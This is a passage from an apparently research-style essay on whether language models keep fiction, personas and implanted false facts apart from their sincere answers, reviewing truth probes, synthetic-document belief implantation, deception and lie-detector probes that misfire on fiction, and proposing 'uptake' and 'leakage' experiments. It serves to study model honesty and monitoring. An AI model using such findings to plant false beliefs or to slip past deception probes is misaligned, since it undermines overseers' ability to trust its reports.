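After fine-tuning, the accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for truths from the same era. Fine-tuning raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before. The probe already scored mistakes such as the aether as less false than ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because they are plausible and appear as fact in many old texts.

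In Llama, the effect is also less specific to the person than its name suggests. At layer 30, the gap was +0.88 after 32 facts from the right person's life, +0.67 after facts from other personas' lives, and about +0.35 after encyclopedia facts. Much of the gap may therefore come from reading about historical people, or from having any long context, though layer 30 is again a doubtful place to measure it. In Qwen, only the right person's facts produced a positive gap.

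Persona-tuned models were more likely to defend statements that the probe scored higher. They defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one above. I'd therefore call role-play shallow but not purely verbal. The persona shifts the model's assessment slightly towards the persona's view, but true statements still score much higher than the persona's mistakes.

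### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A persona comes with a whole worldview. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted one false fact at a time and measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
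- **Robustness:** whether it keeps the fact under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether a probe classifies the fact as true.

The study used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. It implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second edited the model's weights directly, which worked poorly. The third trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

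Prompted models and document-trained models both used the facts in indirectly related tasks. Under pressure, the prompted models often abandoned the facts, while the document-trained models kept most of them. The obviously false facts were less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

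Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on multiple-choice questions in chat format, then applied it to questions about the implanted facts. Whether the facts were implanted by prompting or by document training, the probe usually classified the false answer as true and the right answer as false, except for the most obvious errors. So a system prompt can reverse a truth probe's classifications, even though the persona prompts in the earlier study did not.

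### The signature that prompting leaves

A reversed probe shows that one direction fails to mark the falsehood, but another might still do so. To look for one, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Because half of the implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact had been implanted.

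This stricter probe still classified prompted falsehoods as false. It also classified most of the falsehoods learned from training documents as false, but it failed on all five about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about slightly earlier events. For the falsehoods it missed, the researchers found no direction that both classified the falsehood as false and worked on other topics.

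One likely reason is that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If the model has learned that Kansas voters rejected an amendment on abortion in 2022, it can still retrieve this when given a prompt in which they approved it, and the conflict may leave a trace. Training on documents changes the weights, so when the original training contained little or nothing against the new fact, there may be no conflict left to detect. This explanation fits the role of plausibility, but the experiment didn't test it. It also can't explain a trace in prompts about events the model had never learned about.

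Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. They broke down a similar probe for the document-trained model into separate features. One feature responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the Moon, which makes it a candidate for a frame tag. Others responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly have been detecting their style.

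### Training a model to pretend

In the same study, when the model was prompted to pretend that a claim was true, it answered as if it were, but it usually dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its own reasoning.

Adding a warning to each training document that its content was false made the model less likely to accept the obvious errors, but not the others. The researchers then trained a model on conversations whose system prompt said the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction was less effective in documents than in conversations.

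Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed a role-playing part of the model but not the part that gives sincere answers. They inferred this from the model's answers and did not locate either part.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Negation Neglect*, that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false made them treat the claim as true. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents were presented as fictitious. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-metre gold medal, and the trained models predicted that he would easily beat an amateur sprinter. With specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%. Labelling a claim as fiction during training therefore protects a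 model much less than having it practise treating the claim as pretence.

### Why conversations reverse a probe and personas don't

The conversations about chakras and consciousness described earlier come from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They reversed the truth direction on their own topics, while persona prompts only shifted it. The studies differ in several ways at once:

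| | Persona prompts | Long conversations | Prompted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the probe reads | End of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | Answer letter in the model's turn |
| What the probe learned from | Plain statements | Yes-or-no answers, with and without opposite day | Multiple-choice answers |
| Is the pretence obvious? | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| Does the context discuss the tested claims? | Rarely | Its topic, at length | Yes, in detail |
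| Result | Small shift | Reversal on the topic | Reversal, except for obvious errors |

**Token position.** An answer word such as "Yes" may carry more information about which answer the context calls for than the end of a full sentence does. This might explain why, in the study of implanted facts, the reversal was weaker for full-sentence replies than for answer letters. But the probe also worked less well on full sentences in the original model, so this explanation is a conjecture.

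A model might represent its own claims differently from a user's. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their measurements with the statement in the model's turn and report no significant change, so the turn alone doesn't explain the difference. But in the scripted argument about consciousness, the scores swung with the side the model was playing, so the speaker still matters in some settings. Slocum and colleagues found that the same false text affected answers least in a system prompt and most when it appeared to come from a web search.

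The science-fiction stories and persona prompts were obvious pretence, and neither reversed the probe. This supports the idea that models keep open pretence separate from what they represent as actually true. But opposite day is just as explicit, and it reversed an ordinary truth probe. The evidence is only partial, because nobody has used one probe to compare the same claims in open and hidden pretence.

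Topic is the explanation with the most support, because the conversations reversed the probe's output mainly on their own subject. Prompted facts also reversed it, and those prompts argued for the exact claim being tested. A prompt that describes Darwin's life and style, however, may never mention the aether. This is still a conjecture about why the studies differ, since they also used different models and questions.

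**Probe training.** Both studies that found reversals trained their probes on answers, so those probes may have tracked whichever answer was called for, as in Jayabahu's game. The persona probe was trained on plain statements instead. The opposite-day refit is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Applying each study's probe to the other's prompts would be a better test, but neither study did so.

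One experiment could separate most of these explanations. A model playing Darwin would discuss the aether for ten turns. In one version, the user would first propose a role-play. In the other, the model's replies would be the same but nobody would mention a role. The researcher would then apply both kinds of probe to full statements and to yes-or-no answers, about the aether and about subjects that never came up. If the effect depends on topic, the probe readings should reverse for the aether in both versions and for nothing else. If open pretence protects the model's assessment, the readings should reverse only in the version without the role-play.

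### The role-play account

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play, without attributing human-like mental states to it. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, apply this account to the reversals they observed. In their view, the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, while its knowledge stays the same.

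The account fits the persona results well. A model fine-tuned to play Darwin can assert that the aether exists, then withdraw the claim while staying in character, and the probe still scores the claim well below true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the model already contains such characters and that light training only selects one.

It fits less well with the fact that recovery was only partial after the model criticised its own replies about chakras. The probe's margin on general facts also shrank after that exchange, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that playing a critic may make the model less confident.

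Implanted facts are harder for the role-play account to explain, because a model trained on documents containing a false fact uses that fact without playing any character and defends it against another model's arguments. A supporter of the account could reply that the model is now playing an assistant who believes the fact. But if every lasting change counts as a new role, the account predicts nothing beyond what we would expect from a change in the model's own assessment. Chalmers (2025) distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. Persona prompts look closer to playing a role, while emergent misalignment and the most plausible implanted facts look closer to realising one.

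## When a readable frame tag amounts to quarantine

A probe may detect from a model's activations that a passage is fiction, even though the passage still influences what the model says about the real world. Quarantine is a stronger property than this detectability. We say framed content is quarantined when it affects the model's answers inside the frame but not its sincere answers outside it. A sincere answer is one the model gives when nobody has asked it to pretend.

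### From a readable tag to a contained story

If a probe perfectly identifies the sentences of a novel that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the activations carry a frame tag, but the model may not use it. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), for example, models answered questions about made-up concepts and could choose the option that the concept doesn't exist. They chose it much less often than they recognised the same material as unreal when asked directly.

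*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) found a larger failure of the same kind. Models wrote lines for characters in 480 scenes that contained facts hidden from the character. Each scene had a twin in which only the hidden fact differed. For example, a key might be in a clock in one scene and in a vase in its twin. How often characters in the first scene mention the vase shows how often they would name a hidden fact by guessing. Characters written by 11 open-weight models used information from speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Yet most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive.

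In Zhang's scenes, content leaks into a frame rather than out of one, but in either case a model can have the information needed to keep the content separate, and even state it, without applying it.

A model may also use a tag only to pick its current answer. The direction that switches the model between answering from the text and answering from memory does this, and the signal for outdated beliefs hasn't been shown to do more. The switch can work in either setting without the model marking Rome as fictional, so a later question that doesn't specify a source could still get the answer "Rome".

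Finally, the tag may be lost when the story ends. A tag stored at the novel's own words is still there ten turns later, because the activations at those words don't change. But if the signal exists only at the end of a question about the novel, the model has to compute it again for the next question. Even a stored tag fails if later positions copy "Rome" from the novel without the tag.

### Uptake and leakage

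Two measures can show whether a frame contains its content. The definitions are ours, and the studies below don't use them. Both compare the novel with a control story of similar length that never mentions the tower:

uptake = P("Rome" when asked about the story, after the novel) − P("Rome" to the same question, after the control story)

leakage = P("Rome" when asked about the real world, after the novel) − P("Rome" to the same question, after the control story)

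In this invented example, both probabilities are 0.01 after the control story.

| Model | "Rome" when asked about the story | "Rome" when asked about the world | Uptake | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| A, with the tag removed | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Model A has high uptake and almost no leakage, which is the pattern quarantine would produce in a model's outputs. Model B has no leakage, but only because its answers don't use what the novel says. Model C answers according to the novel even when the questions are about the real world.

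The last row is the causal test. Removing the tag leaves model A's answers about the story nearly unchanged but raises leakage to 0.40, so the tag was keeping the story out of its sincere answers. If uptake had also fallen sharply, the edit might have damaged the model's record of the story. The researcher also has to make the same edit after the control story, to check whether the edit itself makes "Rome" more likely.

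Leakage should be near zero for individual questions as well as on average. If one story makes its false answer 20 percentage points more likely and another makes its false answer 20 points less likely, the average leakage is zero even though both stories changed the model's sincere answers.

### Asking about reality after a supposition

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) reports a similar test on models that are now very old. One item begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and continues either "Families would feed cats with" or "In reality, families feed cats with". The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to "cabbages" and "fish". The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of about 10,700 generated items on which the model assigned the higher probability to the answer that fits the supposition. The last two are calculated from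 those percentages using our definitions.

| Model | No supposition | Inside it | After "In reality" | Uptake | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 14.7 | 71.3 | 28.0 | 56.6 | 13.3 |
| MPNet | 36.6 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 |
| GPT-2 | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 22.2 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa | 47.2 | 61.4 | 57.3 | 14.2 | 10.1 |

GPT-2's leakage nearly equals its uptake. It probably associated "vegetarians" with "cabbages" and was little affected by whether the sentence was about reality. GPT-3 did much better, but on a smaller set of 128 items from an earlier psychology experiment, its leakage was 37.5 points and its uptake was 50.1. The baseline sentences lacked "In reality", so a little of the measured leakage may come from this difference in wording.

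In another experiment, they replaced the cats with "the pets", so that the model could not rely on knowledge of the animals' diet. They compared a supposition ("If the pets were vegetarians") with an assertion ("Because the pets are vegetarians"), each followed by "In fact, people feed the pets with". The supposition implies that the pets are not vegetarians, so it should not make the model favour cabbages. Yet it raised the share of items where GPT-3 preferred cabbages by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 41.6 for the assertion. The supposition therefore had 63% of the assertion's effect in GPT-3, and 91% in GPT-2.

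Newer models would probably do far better on such short items, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely repeated a passage's false answer when told to use their own knowledge. But that experiment tested only facts the models could remember. The pets are harder because the model has no remembered fact to rely on.

### Content that escapes without a direct question

A model could answer every direct question about the tower correctly and still let the novel affect its other work. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They then showed a second model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. It was right 79% of the time for stories by Llama 4 and 78% for those by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing, although no story contained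 its secret word. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Telling the models to avoid every theme connected with the word mostly reversed the effect. The second model now did worse than chance, at 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4, because the writers steered so far from the secret. An average can hide this negative leakage. In one story written to hide "patience", a man hurls a plate at a wall and speeds off in his car.

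Short jokes didn't reveal the secret word, largely because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the word was. Short factual answers may likewise show little of a novel's influence, so a leakage test also needs longer tasks. But a secret word isn't a claim about the world, and choosing a lighthouse as a setting isn't a factual mistake. The experiment shows that telling a model to keep a word out of a text doesn't stop the word from shaping it, but not that the model has come to treat anything pretended as true.

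Attributing a trait to one person also doesn't stop its associations from affecting what a model writes about someone else. *Guilt by Association* (2026) used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" and found that the mention of koalas still influenced what the models wrote about Michael. I suspect that a story's associations affect what a model writes outside the story much more easily than its claims do, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

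For changes in the opinions a model states, the best-known figures come from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a question, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. These are the percentages of stated positions that changed:

| Model | After a debate | After being persuaded | After reading | After research |
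|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The debates and persuasion lasted up to ten rounds and were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. The reading and research were about politics. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate, less often than its stated positions did. Claude's choices changed in 40.0% of cases, more often than its stated positions did.

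These figures do not measure leakage as defined above, because nobody labelled the arguments or the books as pretence, and changing one's mind after hearing an argument can be reasonable. The debates come closest to a frame because each model had to argue for one side, but the other model was also trying to convince it. The study does show that a model's second answer to a question depends heavily on the conversation since its first. A leakage experiment therefore needs a control conversation of the same length. It also needs questions about the frame's own subject, because answers about general facts mostly stayed the same even after the role-play conversations that reversed answers about chakras.

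In one case, framing did contain the content's effect on behaviour. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put risky financial advice in a model's context and measured how often the model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The rate was 0% when the advice appeared as quoted documents, but 68% when the prompt also asked the model to continue in the preceding style. Harmless advice with the same request gave 0%, so the effect needed both the harmful content and the request to continue. The experiment doesn't show whether an internal tag produced this strong containment or whether nothing prompted the model to imitate the documents.

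In Zhang's scenes, the leak also stopped when the model received only what the character could observe. Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked even with the full scene, but changing the layout and the character description together raised the leak scores of two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model reliably avoids leaking.

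### What would make the tag a representation

Philosophers have proposed standards for when an internal pattern represents something, and these standards help define what would count as a frame tag. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding lists three: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four for a belief-like state, which they treat as matters of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

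Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards for a model's assessment of what is true, but most of them carry over to a tag that marks content as fictional:

| Standard | What it asks of a frame tag |
|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | A probe can tell clear cases apart, such as a novel and a news report |
| Coherence | If the tag marks "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it also marks "Rome has the Eiffel Tower" and what follows from it in the novel |
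| Uniformity | The same probe works for stories about cities, medicine or history |
| Use | Changing the tag changes how the model treats the content |
| Misrepresentation | The model can mistake a true report for fiction, and then treats the report as fiction |

Misrepresentation is the disputed criterion. Harding includes it because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since anything that represents a claim as true could do so wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task. I think it is worth keeping as a test for a frame tag. The tag would explain a mistake if, for example, a true report written in the style of a fairy tale triggered it and the model then disregarded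 the report when answering a sincere question.

Whether the model uses the information matters most for quarantine, and Harding describes how to test this. The researcher changes an activation vector so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while leaving the rest of the vector alone. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Leaving the rest alone is hard because the same vector carries many properties, and an edit that erases "fiction" may also erase "strange" or "literary". For quarantine, the edit should specifically make the model worse at answering questions about the real world, while it answers questions about the story as well as before.

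None of these standards requires a tag to last. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss how a model's earlier beliefs should relate to its later ones, but decide against adding a requirement until researchers have better ways to measure that relationship. A frame tag could therefore meet every standard in the table while the model processes the novel and still fail to contain the novel's claims once it ends.

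### Lie detectors that respond to fiction

A tag for fiction shouldn't also respond to lies or arithmetic, but work on lie detectors suggests that this is hard to achieve. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* trained a linear probe on the activations of Mistral-7B as the model produced facts and lies. The probe recognised new lies well, but it also gave much lower honesty scores to science-fiction stories than to factual writing, although a model that writes a story on request isn't lying.

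The probe also responded to correct answers. It responded to code that prints "do as i say" ten times, and much less to code that prints "hello world". It responded to a subtraction problem about "qubiots", an invented word, but not to the same problem about dollars. The author concludes that the probe may detect whenever the model is doing something other than recalling facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also reports a deception probe that flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Its researchers suspect that the probe may even treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role, such as a company spokesperson, calls for a lie.

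Adding pairs of fiction and lies to a logistic-regression probe's training data, with the fiction labelled as honest, stopped the probe from responding to stories. It still responded to correct reasoning, so it had learned an exception for stories rather than a better way to detect lies.

These probes show that stories leave a readable trace. But if the trace only marks text as not recalled from memory, it applies to original code as much as to a novel, and erasing it would test the wrong thing. A detector that responds while a model writes a story also doesn't show whether the story's content will stay out of later answers.

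### If a model has nothing but frames

The definition of leakage assumes that a model has sincere answers to protect. One objection, which extends the role-play account, is that a model has only frames. On this view, the helpful assistant that a chatbot plays by default is another character. A "sincere" question prompts the model to answer as that character, and the model has no privileged assessment behind the character for quarantine to protect.

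Hofweber and colleagues offer an argument that supports the objection for base models but weakens it for assistants. In their account, a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. Training a base model rewards only the prediction of text. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicts text well, it does everything it is supposed to do, so nothing in the model counts as a belief. Later training can reward truthful answers, and the states that produce those answers may then acquire truth as their standard. That would make the assistant different from a pirate character, who makes no mistake by saying false things about his ship. The argument's weak point is that human raters reward what they think is true, or what pleases them.

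I think the best reply is that quarantine needs only a reference point, whether or not models have beliefs. The default assistant can serve as one even if it is a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a model's default belief as the position its default assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. We can then ask whether playing a flat-earther changes the assistant's later answers, which matters because people rely on those answers whatever produces them.

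The same work gives evidence that the assistant's position remains readable while another character is speaking. Its data set has 8,916 responses from three models, which answered as the ordinary assistant and as 15 personas who reject basic facts, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers placed the assistant's true answer and the persona's false one after the same persona prompt, so the prompt couldn't reveal which was which. On Llama 3.3 70B, two existing probes scored AUROCs of 0.33 and 0.44 at identifying the true answers, worse than guessing. The researchers' own probe scored 0.976, and at least 0.900 on all three models. Its training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, which kept it from relying on whether an answer followed instructions. It did worst on personas from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

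This doesn't refute the objection. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so their probe may track the facts rather than the assistant's view of them. And if another probe could recover the flat-earther's position equally well while the assistant is speaking, the assistant's view would be just one of several that the model represents. The objection may be right about the model's underlying representations, but that is no reason to stop measuring leakage.

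After a long conversation, some other character may answer a question meant for the assistant. This complicates the measurement, so the answers should be compared with those from a fresh conversation. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* adds that a model asked about its beliefs only has to give a reasonable answer, and probably doesn't look up an internal record to do so. An experiment on leakage should therefore also include tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it, as the tests of belief depth did, and a frozen truth probe tested on crossed data.

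### A decisive experiment

The following protocol combines Zhang's twins with Harding's test of use.

1. **Choose the facts.** Half are facts that the model gets right in five out of five tries, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The other half are plausible details that it can't know, such as which street a village library is on.
2. **Write four texts for each fact.** One story changes the fact, and its twin changes it to something else, such as Madrid instead of Rome. A news report makes the same change as the first story, and a control story leaves the subject out. For the library, which has no known street to change, the stories and the report simply name one. The stories take place in an ordinary world and also contain true statements.
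3. **End the story.** The user says that the story is over and talks about something else for a few turns. Separate copies of the conversation then continue with a question about the story, a plain question about the world, or a task such as planning a trip to see the tower.
4. **Find the tag.** A probe learns to tell the stories from the reports on half of the topics and has to work on the rest. It must mark true sentences in a story as well as false ones, so that it can't be a truth probe under another name.
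5. **Remove it.** The researcher erases the tag at the story's words in every layer where a probe can read it, before the model processes the questions, and checks that newly trained probes can't recover it. Erasing random directions, and the direction for literary style, shows how much damage any such edit does.
6. **Add it to the news reports.** If the tag contains content, the model should still be able to say what the report stated, but should stop relying on it in sincere answers.

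The twins separate leakage from confusion. If the Rome story makes the model less sure of Paris, "Madrid" may become more likely too, and only the extra probability of "Rome" comes from the story's content. The village library is a harder test because the model has no memory of it, whereas a strong memory of Paris could keep leakage low even without a tag. The model should adopt the library's street name after a report but not after a story.

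| Uptake after removal | Leakage after removal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Rises | The tag contains the story |
| Unchanged | Still near zero | Something else contains it, such as the wording of the question or a second tag |
| Unchanged | High before and after | The tag is readable but contains nothing |
| Falls | Unchanged | The tag helps the model find the story's answer |
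| Falls | Rises | The tag does both jobs, or the edit did wider damage |

The experiment needn't be large, since about 135 facts in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in leaked answers from 2% to 10% when the tag is removed. The result in the second row would need the most follow-up. The researcher could repeat the test with a question that doesn't mention reality, then erase any other signal that still distinguishes the stories from the reports. The clearest positive result for the library would be that a story without its tag changes the model's sincere answers as much as the news report does.
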